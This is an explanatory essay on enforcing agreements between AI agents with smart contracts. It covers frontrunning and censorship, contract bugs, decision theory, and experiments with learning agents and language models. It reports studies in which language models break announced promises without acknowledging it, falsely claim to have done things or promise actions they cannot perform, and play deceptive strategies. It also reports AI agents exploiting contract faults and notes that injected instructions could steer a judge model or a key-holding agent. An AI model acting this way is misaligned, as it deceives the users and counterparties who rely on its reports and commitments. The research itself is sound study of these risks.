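A transaction usually waits in public view before it takes effect. A block producer, the operator that assembles the next batch of transactions, chooses which waiting ones to include and in what order. It can run each one in advance to see its effect, then add transactions of its own. Other traders can also watch the queue and pay the producer for a favourable position. The profit available from choosing, ordering and adding transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

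Suppose a seller offers ten hours of computing time at $100 an hour, and the next-cheapest seller charges $110. An agent submits an order for ten hours at up to $110 an hour. The producer places its own order first, buys all ten hours at $100 and offers them at $110. The agent's order then goes through, and the agent pays $1,100 instead of $1,000. The producer keeps the $100 difference. This is called frontrunning. In backrunning, the producer acts immediately after someone else, for example by selling just after a large order has raised the price.

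The agent could protect itself by setting a limit of $101, but its order would then fail if the price really had risen. It could also use encryption or a hash commitment to hide the order until the producer had fixed the order's place in the queue. Both methods add delay, and a hash commitment also requires a second transaction to reveal the order.

Sun and colleagues compare frontrunning to a dishonest auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. But an auctioneer who sees both bids can add a fake $99 bid and collect $99.

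In their other example, two drivers reach a junction and a mediator sends a random signal that tells each one to go fast, go cautiously or stop. Each driver gets 4.3 points on average by obeying. If the signal tells one to go cautiously and the other to stop, the first gets 6 points by obeying and 7 by going fast. The drivers can remove this temptation by committing to destroy more than 1 point whenever they disobey. But this commitment doesn't prevent a driver from bribing the mediator to tell it to go fast and the other to stop every time. The driver would then get 7 points each time, an average gain of about 2.7 before paying the bribe. One such result would not prove that the mediator had cheated, because a random signal could also have produced it.

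Penalties may not deter cheating when the possible gains vary widely. A deposit that makes cheating unprofitable on most days can be too small when an unusually valuable set of transactions arrives. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss.

Control over transaction order also affects who can commit first. When the first visible contract determines how two agents divide their gains from trade, a block producer could sell that position to the higher bidder and so take some of those gains.

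### Validators who leave transactions out

A contract can act on a payment or complaint only if the transaction carrying it is added to the blockchain. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* notes that if the producer of a new batch of transactions ignores a valid one, the rest of the network has limited ways to force it in. Under a planned change, several validators, the operators that check new batches and agree on which to accept, would list the transactions they had seen waiting. Validators could then refuse to support a batch that omitted the listed transactions.

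An agent whose transactions are being ignored is more likely to miss a short deadline. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. If the producers of 90% of blocks ignored an agent's transaction, and the network chose each producer independently, the transaction would have about a 7% chance of missing a five-minute deadline and practically no chance of missing a one-hour deadline. A contract that rules against a party for not responding should therefore allow much more time than a transaction normally needs.

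Validators may also try to exclude one another. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, show that a group with enough voting power can shut out the remaining validators and take their rewards. In their model, joining such a group is an equilibrium for profit-seeking validators, and a public message is enough to bring the group together. The result assumes that no single validator is too powerful and that the exclusion stays small enough to go undetected. If people noticed, the currency's price could collapse and the group could lose more than it had gained. The paper does not show that validators on Ethereum behave this way, but its result means that users cannot rely on the high cost of organising a majority to prevent censorship.

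### Faults in contract code

A contract's code can be wrong even if every validator is honest. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collects 541 attacks on deployed contracts between 2020 and 2026. The attacks made a median profit of $49,000 and a total of about $1.1 billion. Only 153 of the contracts had a design that allowed someone to replace the faulty code.

AI systems can now find some of these faults. Huang and colleagues tested agents on simulated copies of the blockchains as they stood before each attack. The strongest agent overall, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on finding faults, 43.7% on exploiting them and 23.4% on repairing them without breaking the contract. Its simulated exploits in 200 cases were worth $57.4 million, at an average cost of $2.39 per case.

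These results may overstate how well the agents would do against an unfamiliar contract. In the exploitation test, the agents knew what kind of fault to look for and which part of the code contained it. Many of the attacks were also old enough that descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 attacks that happened after the release of every model they used. The best agent found 65% of the faults, but no agent turned a fault into a working exploit in 110 attempts without hints.

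Research fellows at Anthropic and the training programme MATS used AI models to search 2,849 recently deployed contracts for unknown faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two, and in simulation their exploits were worth $3,694. GPT-5 cost $3,476 to run, or about $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. More capable models have appeared since all three tests, and attacks become more profitable as models improve or get cheaper.

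Defenders can use the same models to check a contract before anyone puts money into it. But they have to find every serious fault, because an attacker needs only one. If thousands of agents use copies of the same escrow contract, a single fault can expose all their deposits, so an attacker might find the contract worth studying even if each copy holds little.

### Keys and machines

A contract accepts any transaction with a valid signature, including one from a thief who has copied an agent's private key. An agent that loses its key may be unable to recover its deposit. Mao and colleagues describe systems in which a language model controls the keys directly, so a malicious message could cause it to make a payment its owner never wanted. Newer Ethereum accounts can give an agent a temporary key with limited powers, but they can also hand control to other code, which can spend the owner's money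 if it is faulty or malicious.

If a provider's server is offline when a complaint arrives, the provider may miss the deadline to respond and lose its deposit even though it did the work. A backup server makes this less likely, but it needs access to the provider's key and gives thieves another target. If a contract relies on remote attestation, anyone who extracts the signing key from an approved processor can make false reports that look genuine.

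### When an ordinary intermediary is cheaper

A bank, marketplace or escrow company could hold the money instead. Ambrosia and Mizrach point out that small investors can already trade shares in milliseconds without commission. Brokers earn money from these customers in other ways, but the example shows that a central record can be very cheap to run. A marketplace could keep a running account of 1,000 translations and settle it at the end of the month without a blockchain.

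Suppose an escrow company charges 0.5%, or $5,000, for the million-dollar contract and holds the same sums for the same time as a smart contract would, so the lost interest is the same. The smart contract saves almost $5,000 in fees, but this saving disappears if faulty code or stolen keys raise the chance of losing the $1.3 million by about 0.4 percentage points. An intermediary may save the parties more by requiring less money in advance. If it can sue the provider or deduct damages from later payments, the provider may not need to lock up $300,000 at all. The intermediary can also reverse an obvious mistake.

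Intermediaries can cheat. Sun and colleagues cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions, in which Google was accused of abusing its position despite having a long-term reputation to protect. A smart contract is most useful when an intermediary would have a strong reason to favour one side, or when the parties cannot agree on an intermediary.

Many of the new standards for agents reintroduce intermediaries. ERC-8183 relies on an evaluator, and Mao and colleagues describe a broker in OKX's protocol that keeps records, checks the buyer's credentials and submits payments. If an evaluator decides whether to pay, the contract can stop it from taking the money, but not from accepting a bribe to rule for one side. If both parties would trust the evaluator to hold the money anyway, the blockchain adds only cost and risk. It also has no benefit when one company owns both agents,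 since the company can control them directly, or when the parties can settle disputes cheaply in court.

Some agents trade without any of these protections. ERC-8183's drafters cite over $3 million in transactions between agents on the Virtuals platform without escrow or verification, though the figure is unaudited. The agents' owners may have considered the sums too small to protect, or may have had no convenient way to protect them.

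A blockchain has the clearest advantage when it can carry out the whole deal itself. Two agents that want to exchange digital tokens can put both transfers in one transaction, which either completes both or cancels both. Neither agent needs a deposit, an evaluator, or the identity of the other's owner.

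## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Experiments with AI agents have mostly left these costs out. Researchers let the agents sign contracts in a simulated game, and the game's code enforces them without fees or delays. The results show whether agents propose sensible terms, accept them and earn more when contracts are reliably enforced.

### Contracts in reinforcement learning

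In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In a game called Cleanup, several agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if the agents clear pollution from a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents neglect the river and the apples stop growing.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents pay one another through contracts. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it. The contract then moves reward between them according to what they do. In the game Cleanup, for example, an agent could offer a payment for each polluted square that another agent cleans. Agents cannot breach the contract, because it leaves them free to take any action and changes only what they earn.

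Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the whole game and propose a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. However, the agent that proposes the contract can keep the entire gain. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it could propose that both players cooperate and that the other player give it 2 points. The proposer would end up with 5 points and the other player with 1, which is what the other player would get from mutual defection.

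The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Cleanup and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so greedy picking exhausts them. The comparison groups were selfish agents without contracts, agents that could give each other gifts, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise the total reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with contracts, trained by a method designed for contracting, earned about as much as the controller, or more. No group can beat a perfectly trained controller, so where the agents did better, the controller had not finished learning.

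### When a language model sets the penalty

Language models need no special training to use a contract, because they can read its terms in their instructions. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Get It Cooperating* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. They fixed the form of the contract for each game, such as a payment by anyone who defects, and the proposing agent chose the amount. The main results come from GPT-4, with ten runs of each of the first two games below and five runs of each version of Harvest.

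| Game | Average reward without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 10 | 30 |
| **Public goods** | 12 | 16.8 |
| **Harvest** | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The figure of 30 is doubtful. In the paper's sample prompt, two shops earn $20 each if both set a low price and $10 each if both set a high price. Under those payoffs, cooperation would double their earnings, not triple them.

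The contract may not explain all the cooperation in the public-goods game either. Each agent could invest up to $100, and the agents split the total plus 20% equally. Selfish agents would have invested nothing and earned nothing, but GPT-4 agents earned 12 of a possible 20 without a contract. The reported totals imply five investors, so an agent that withheld $100 would have been $76 better off. In a published transcript, GPT-4 proposed a penalty of $50, which is too small to deter withholding. With contracts, agents still invested the full amount in 80% of runs. In one of the other runs, one agent refused to sign and invested nothing, and the rest gradually copied it.

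In Harvest, contracts made the apples last 18 rounds on average instead of 13. When only half of the agents could use contracts, those agents earned more, but their lead shrank as the others began picking more aggressively. Agents performed worse when they could choose their partners and the length of each contract. According to *FRP-38*, a summary published by the study's sponsor, Flashbots, GPT-4 sometimes agreed to picking restrictions and then paid penalties for breaking them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 turned down contracts more often. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones might not make the same mistakes.

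### Breaking promises that nothing enforces

Contracts are useful only if agents would otherwise break their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in six one-round games. Each model saw the actions that all players, including itself, had publicly announced, then chose its own action privately. The models broke from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two actions, they did so more than 70% of the time when they could gain from it.

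These figures may overstate how readily models break their own promises, because the experimenters wrote the announcements. The announcements also covered every possible combination, including some that no sensible player would make. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break one it had chosen, but a model may have less reason to keep a promise it never made. Some broken promises were also harmless. For example, if too many people announce that they will go to a crowded bar, everyone benefits when one stays at home. Most models broke promises without acknowledging it in their written reasoning.

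### CT-Bench: contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let models make their own promises and write their own contracts. They tested the models with CT-Bench, a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. The players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. To move onto a square, a player must use up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, because the goal square is green. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but gets nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. If both take the shortest routes, they can earn 140 points between them.

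On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself, and instructed them to care only about their own scores.

In the main version, players cannot swap chips directly. They promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, and either can refuse when the time comes. For example, Red can let Blue pay for its last blue square, reach the goal, and then leave Blue stranded. Before the game, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate one of three types of contract:

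- **A coded chip contract** lists the squares each player will pay for. A separate model, the judge, turns the negotiation into a structured list, and both players must approve it. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- **A natural-language chip contract** covers the same kind of promise but consists of the negotiation itself. The judge rereads the conversation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
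- **A coded points contract** makes a player that reaches the goal give the other up to 20 points. This rewards players for helping each other finish.

The table shows the players' combined score as a share of the maximum, averaged over all 80 boards. The last column shows the share of promised payments that players without a contract refused or could not make.

| Model | No contract | Coded chips | Natural language | Coded points | Broken promises |
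|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 23% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 13% |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 53% |
| **Qwen-3-235B** | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 39% |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 94% |
| **Average** | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 32% |

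Nearly all of the average gain from coded chip contracts came from the three models that did worst without them. Results for the other three changed by no more than 0.02. The contracts helped much less when players could swap chips on the spot, raising the result only from 0.81 to 0.84. This suggests that the contracts helped mainly by making delayed promises reliable.

Games between different models support this explanation. On boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 and kept only 6 of its 102 promises. GPT-4.1 scored an average of 3.2 points without a contract and 48.5 with a coded chip contract. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, and the coded contract did not help in those games. When GPT-4.1 moved first, its score fell from 69.5 without the contract to 60 with it, while Haiku's barely changed.

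### Why natural-language contracts did worse

On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded chip contracts and 46% with natural-language ones. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game of the four that the two players needed, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game.

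With natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 of these extra arrangements per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 with coded contracts. Models that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time when it was in natural language and 74% of the time when it was coded. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that did not cover everything they needed. The results by model fit this account, since natural-language contracts reduced the scores of Maverick and Haiku, which had done well by making arrangements as they went along.

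The judge's mistakes don't explain much of the difference. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found three errors, although they do not report how often it wrongly rejected a move. Players with a coded contract also saw a clear list of terms and had to approve it, while players with a natural-language contract had only the conversation, which may have contributed to the difference. A written summary in plain English might have reduced the difference, but the experiment did not include one.

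### Who gained on unequal boards

On boards where only Red could finish alone, coded chip contracts raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Red could have done better, for example when Blue needs one red chip and Red can take an equally short route that crosses two blue squares. If Red uses a chip for one of Blue's steps and Blue uses chips for two of Red's, Red finishes with 75 points instead of 70 and Blue with 65 instead of 0.

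The models rarely found such deals. On these boards, no game without contracts left both players better off than if they had played alone, compared with 6% of games with coded chip contracts. Finding a better deal requires planning the contract and a new route together, and in about half of these contracts the players simply covered equal numbers of squares.

Points contracts let players bargain harder, perhaps because two numbers are easier to compare than two routes. In one negotiation, Red opened by demanding all 20 points Blue would get for finishing and settled for 18. GPT-4.1 also bargained harder as Red when it could see Blue's position and chips, and gained a net 12.9 points on average instead of 5.1. The player that opened the negotiation got about 60% of the promised points even when neither player had an advantage on the board.

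Each model played each board only once with each contract type, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. Across those five runs, the share of games in which both players finished varied by up to 3 percentage points with coded contracts, 4 without a contract and 10 with natural-language contracts. The ranking of contract types stayed the same, but small differences between models could be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and some made basic errors. In one published negotiation, a GPT-4.1 agent insisted it could finish alone on a board where neither player could. A stronger model might need contracts less because it trades better, or gain more from them because it negotiates better terms.

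### Promises an agent cannot carry out

An agent may also make a promise it cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied such promises to users. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes, for example, cannot send a reminder it offered to send at 9 a.m. In a commercial contract, such an agent would lose its deposit even if it had every reason to perform.

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as sending a reminder or reporting when a job finished. Each model answered them in several set-ups, one without tools and others where it could schedule tasks, save memories or pass requests to a person. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) gave faulty replies in 45.9% of cases. They promised something they could not do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done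 something they had not in 8.7%. The failure rate was lower for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at 4.4%, mostly because it admitted what it could not do.

The 45.9% depends partly on the choice of requests, about half of which the researchers wrote themselves. With no tools, the small models failed on 26.2% of requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. Two people checked a sample and found that it had classed some honest refusals as failures. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues estimate that the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time.

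With a scheduling tool, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. But some still promised a reminder without setting one. This happened for 7.6% of promises that required a tool, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details.

Tang and colleagues tested three remedies. Telling the models when they would run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. An instruction to either use the right tool or refuse worked better, but it also made the models refuse more reminders they could have set. The third remedy checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite any faulty one. It reduced failures the most and caused fewer needless refusals, but did not set the missing reminders.

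The check needs only the conversation, the agent's tool calls and a description of what its software can do. If remote attestation confirmed that description, another agent could in principle run the same check before signing a contract.

### Models that write and read programs

Agents can also commit by submitting programs that read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models understand such programs. Each model read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the names of the strategies, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that made random choices.

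An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent predicts another's move correctly with probability *a*, whichever move it is, and cooperates only when it predicts cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other agent earns 3*a* on average by cooperating and 5(1 − *a*) + *a* by defecting, so cooperating earns more when *a* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. But the 88% is an average over existing programs, and a defector could write a new one to mislead the predicting agent and would need only one that succeeds.

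In the same study, copies of the model Kimi K2 also wrote programs to play against each other. Some copies were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when that would raise their score. Their programs played ten rounds in each of ten stages, and after each stage the agents could read their opponent's program and rewrite their own. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, both cooperative and deceptive populations could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

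These games provide only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because repeated play can also sustain cooperation. After the first stage, the programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules based on the opponent's past moves, such as tit for tat.

Lin and colleagues have a model repeatedly revise its program in response to its opponent's program, using the score and automatic tests of the code as feedback. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents collect food together. Players in these settings mostly benefit from working together, so the results provide less evidence about whether the method can overcome a temptation to defect.

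A language model can also help prove what programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome of every pairing among eight programs. They wrote some of the proofs by hand and obtained others from an agent based on Claude models. Lean's proof checker verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

### Simulated enforcement and real contracts

In all the experiments with binding agreements, the researchers' software enforced the terms.

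| Experiment | How the agreement took effect | What an agent could lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Christoffersen and colleagues** | The simulator adjusted each agent's reward | Simulated reward |
| **Yan and colleagues** | Code transferred rewards after each round | The agreed penalty |
| **CT-Bench, coded chips** | The game transferred chips | Its whole score, if it ran out of promised chips |
| **CT-Bench, natural language** | The game transferred chips when the judge ruled that the contract applied | Chips it had promised |
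| **Open-source games** | The simulator ran the submitted programs | Points in the game |

None of these agents put real money at risk, paid fees, tied up capital or had to wait for a blockchain to settle a transaction. Even a coded chip contract did not set aside the promised chips, so it worked more like a penalty than an escrow. The software also tracked every move, so no contract needed an oracle to check whether an agent had cleaned a river or reached a goal. The experiments therefore do not test whether agents would choose a suitable deposit for work that is hard to verify.

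The experiments also used selfish opponents, which are less dangerous than attackers. Qwen-3-30B broke its promises, and some agents in the open-source games tried to deceive their opponents, but none could attack the system that enforced the agreement. No experiment allowed an agent to bribe a judge, exploit a fault in the contract's code or deploy a separate contract that threatened its counterparty.

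Yan and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate language-model agents by inserting instructions into the text the agents read. They suggest limiting which contracts agents can sign and formally checking the terms. Natural-language contracts may be especially vulnerable to these attacks. In CT-Bench, for example, the judge rereads the whole negotiation before each move, so a player could hide instructions to the judge in an offer. Wyse and colleagues did not test such an attack.

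## Whether binding contracts replace reasoning about predictors

In CT-Bench, an enforced contract greatly improved GPT-4.1's results against a partner that broke nearly all its promises, although neither model had to get better at predicting the other. This fits a more general argument that contracts make reasoning about predictors unnecessary. A causal decision theorist signs any contract whose consequences are worth its cost. Others respond to the contract, so they don't need to predict how the agent reasons. If every situation that rewards predictable cooperation also offered a suitable contract, a causal decision theorist would earn as much as a functional decision theorist, minus the cost of the contracts.

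### Cases a contract can solve

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins cooperate if they follow functional decision theory and defect if they follow causal decision theory.

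In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. Cooperating becomes the better choice, even for causal reasoners, if both twins sign a contract that destroys a deposit of more than $1,000 when a twin defects. The contract takes effect only if both sign, and causal reasoners sign because it can raise their payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. It would work just as well for two strangers who reason differently. Without a contract, functional decision theory recommends cooperating with a stranger only if there is reason to think that the stranger's choice depends on the agent's reasoning.

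Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the hitchhiker will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The hitchhiker values being rescued at $1,000,000. A causal reasoner would gain nothing by paying once it reached the city. It knows this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves without it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would pay, so it usually gets the ride.

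Suppose instead that the hitchhiker puts the fare into a smart contract that pays the driver when they reach the city. A causal reasoner does this because its life is worth far more to it than $1,000. The table is based on the assumption that the driver misjudges honest and dishonest hitchhikers equally often, and it excludes fees.

| Hitchhiker | Chance of a ride | Expected gain over being left behind |
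|---|---|---|
| **Would not pay** | 1% | $10,000 |
| **Would pay without a contract** | 99% | $989,010 |
| **Puts the fare in escrow** | 100% | $999,000 |

Escrow works better than even a sincere promise, because the driver sometimes mistakes an honest hitchhiker for a liar. But the hitchhiker needs a phone signal and access to $1,000, and the contract needs evidence of arrival. If the money were refunded unless the hitchhiker confirmed arrival, a causal reasoner would stay silent once in the city. If the driver's word were enough to release the money, she could take it and drive off alone. A signed record from a clinic in the city would solve both problems.

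### A deposit in Newcomb's problem

A deposit also changes Newcomb's problem if the agent locks it up before the prediction. Suppose the agent puts $1,500 into a contract that destroys the money if the agent takes both boxes. Taking the second box would then add $1,000 but lose the $1,500 deposit, so a causal reasoner takes only the opaque box. The predictor can work this out from the contract. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the deposit raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, and the agent gets the deposit back. Any deposit above $1,000 has this effect if the contract can verify which boxes the agent takes.

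*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would take only that box. A causal reasoner again expects $11,000, and a binding commitment raises this to $990,010. The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty and the agent can take the $1,000 in the first box. A contract would therefore need to destroy the deposit only if the agent took both boxes when both were full.

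A deposit avoids a common objection to relying on commitments. A participant in the discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough* points out that someone who "precommits" to doing the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to do them. Likewise, an agent that has resolved to take one box will have no causal reason to do so when it faces the boxes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers it uncontroversial that an agent should bind itself before the prediction if it can, but he means a stronger form of binding that turns the agent into an automaton, which later carries out its plan without deciding anything. With a deposit, the agent still makes a choice but needs no willpower, because the deposit changes the payoffs so that causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

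### When the prediction comes first

The deposit works only if the agent makes it before the prediction. If the agent learns of the boxes afterwards, a contract can no longer influence their contents. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. No commitment by the agent can cause her to fill the box, so a causal reasoner still takes both boxes even if it can bind itself. It usually gets only $1,000, while an agent that follows functional decision theory takes one box and usually gets the million.

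Something similar could happen routinely to software. A buyer could copy a seller's published model at night, test it on sample orders, and decide which of the next day's orders to pay for in advance. An instance of the model that starts in the morning would have had no chance to sign a contract before the buyer decided. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights.

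Before releasing the model, its developer could have placed a deposit with terms that covered every instance. This would be a causal commitment by the developer, but the developer would have to expect the tests and be willing to put up money for instances it might not control.

### No enforcer, no evidence or no warning

*Superrationality and DAOs* (Buterin, 2015) retells Yudkowsky's prisoner's dilemma between players with no shared enforcer. Humanity meets, only once, an AI from another universe that values only paperclips. Each side can try to seize part of a substance that cures a fatal disease and can also be made into paperclips. If both cooperate, humanity saves two billion lives and the AI gains two paperclips. If both defect, each gets half as much. If only one defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other gets nothing.

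Buterin remarks that the two sides could sign a contract if a god with power over both universes cared only about enforcing agreements. Without such an enforcer, they can't make a binding contract. Functional decision theory doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because each side would need reason to believe that the other had predicted its choice or reasoned in the same way, which is a lot to assume about an alien AI. The agents of two hostile governments might face a more ordinary version of this problem if neither government would accept a court or blockchain it could not control.

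A contract also fails when nobody can verify the act, but prediction can sometimes still help. In the seed company's contract, no evidence showed whether the research agent had interviewed the farmers carefully. The client could run a copy of the agent on interviews that people had already checked, and hire the agent only if the copy reported them accurately. Once hired, a causal reasoner would have no reason to take care that nobody could observe. An agent that followed functional decision theory would still have a reason, because it would treat how it acts on the job and how the copy acts in the test as a single choice. The method works only if the test resembles the job and the copy does not recognise it as a test.

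Yudkowsky and Soares's case against relying on commitments centers on situations that nobody foresaw. They object that commitments take foresight and planning, may use up resources, and have to be arranged separately for each problem. An agent that follows their theory acts as it would ideally have committed to act, even in situations it never considered. But this helps only if others can predict how the agent will act. A counterpart that knows nothing about the agent's software gets no assurance from the agent's decision theory and may still ask for a deposit.

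### When others predict who will sign

Signing a contract is itself a choice, so others may predict it. Suppose an online marketplace wants its sellers to sign a contract that locks up a deposit. It runs a copy of each new seller's software to predict whether the seller will sign, and is right 99% of the time. It pays $10,000 to each seller it predicts will sign, and never takes the money back. The real seller then decides whether to sign. Signing costs $100 in fees and lost interest and brings no further benefit.

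A seller that reasons causally refuses to sign, because the marketplace has already paid or not paid and refusing saves $100. The copy reasoned the same way, so the seller's expected gain is 1% of $10,000, or $100. A seller that follows functional decision theory signs and expects 0.99 × $10,000 − $100, or $9,800. This is Newcomb's problem, with the cost of signing in place of the $1,000 in the transparent box.

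The seller could solve the problem with an earlier contract that fined it more than $100 for failing to sign the later one. But if the marketplace also based its payment on a prediction about the earlier contract, the seller would have the same reason not to sign that one. Contracts can solve the problem only if the seller makes a commitment early enough to influence the prediction.

The marketplace could avoid this by waiting for the signature before paying. Most counterparties would probably prefer to wait, since a signature is better evidence than a forecast. So signing probably becomes a Newcomb problem only when others have to act before they can see the signed contract.

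Threats can create such cases. In the dataset sale, suppose the seller first runs a copy of the buyer, and deploys its contract, which refuses any price below 90 euros, only if it predicts that the buyer will give in. If the prediction is right 95% of the time, a buyer that would give in expects to gain 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 70 = 13 euros. A buyer that would refuse expects to gain 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 euros, because it rarely faces the contract. A causal reasoner can get the same protection if it manages to bind itself first. But once it faces the seller's contract, it gives in, because gaining 10 euros is better than gaining nothing.

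Prediction could also interfere with the race to commit. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a way for artificial superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) to avoid disaster when their commitments clash. In April 2025 its author became less certain that this would work, because one party might imagine its rival so accurately that the rival could threaten it before it had settled its own commitment. The author still gave the proposal a 75% chance of working.

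### Organisations with public code

In his essay, Buterin considers what happens when agents can partly read one another's intentions. He calls people "leaky" because their expressions and habits reveal some of what they are thinking. He uses the economist David Friedman's argument that pretending to be honest is hard work, because a dishonest person has to decide both what to do and how an honest person would look and behave. If people can tell to some extent who is trustworthy, they can cooperate with those who are and defect against the rest, so being trustworthy becomes an advantage. Buterin calls this kind of cooperation superrationality.

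Large companies are harder to read than individuals, because the department that reassures customers may not know what another department is doing. Buterin suggested that decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, could be easier to read than any person, because their rules run as public code on a blockchain. Outsiders can see how a DAO makes decisions, and it cannot secretly depart from its rules. He presented the idea as a crazy one and did not necessarily give it even a 50% chance of being right.

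How much an organisation's code reveals depends on which decisions it leaves open. Buterin distinguishes simple organisations, which can only adjust a few of their own settings, from ones that can make almost any decision through votes or other procedures. If the code fixes how an organisation will treat its trading partners, publishing it is a causal commitment, and the partners can respond to it without predicting anyone's choice. If members vote on each deal, the partners also have to predict how the members will vote. Buterin acknowledges that outsiders cannot read the people behind an organisation, but argues that the code can favour a particular objective whoever takes part.

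Readers can also misjudge public code. Investors in The DAO, which launched the year after the essay, did not notice the fault that an attacker later exploited. Buterin himself did not expect superrational cooperation to solve public-goods problems. Organisations become more transparent so that others will trade with them, but nobody can exclude a secretive organisation from a public good.

### Does reading a program count as predicting it?

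A contract that reads another program before acting resembles Newcomb's predictor, but whether its counterpart needs predictor-dependent reasoning depends on who still has a choice to make. In Tennenholtz's game, a player chooses a program, which the other program then reads. This choice causes the response, so a causal reasoner has an ordinary reason to submit a program that will secure cooperation. The same applies to Oesterheld's program, which runs its opponent to see what it will do. The opponent's owner submitted the code before the simulation began, so from the owner's position the program is only responding to that code.

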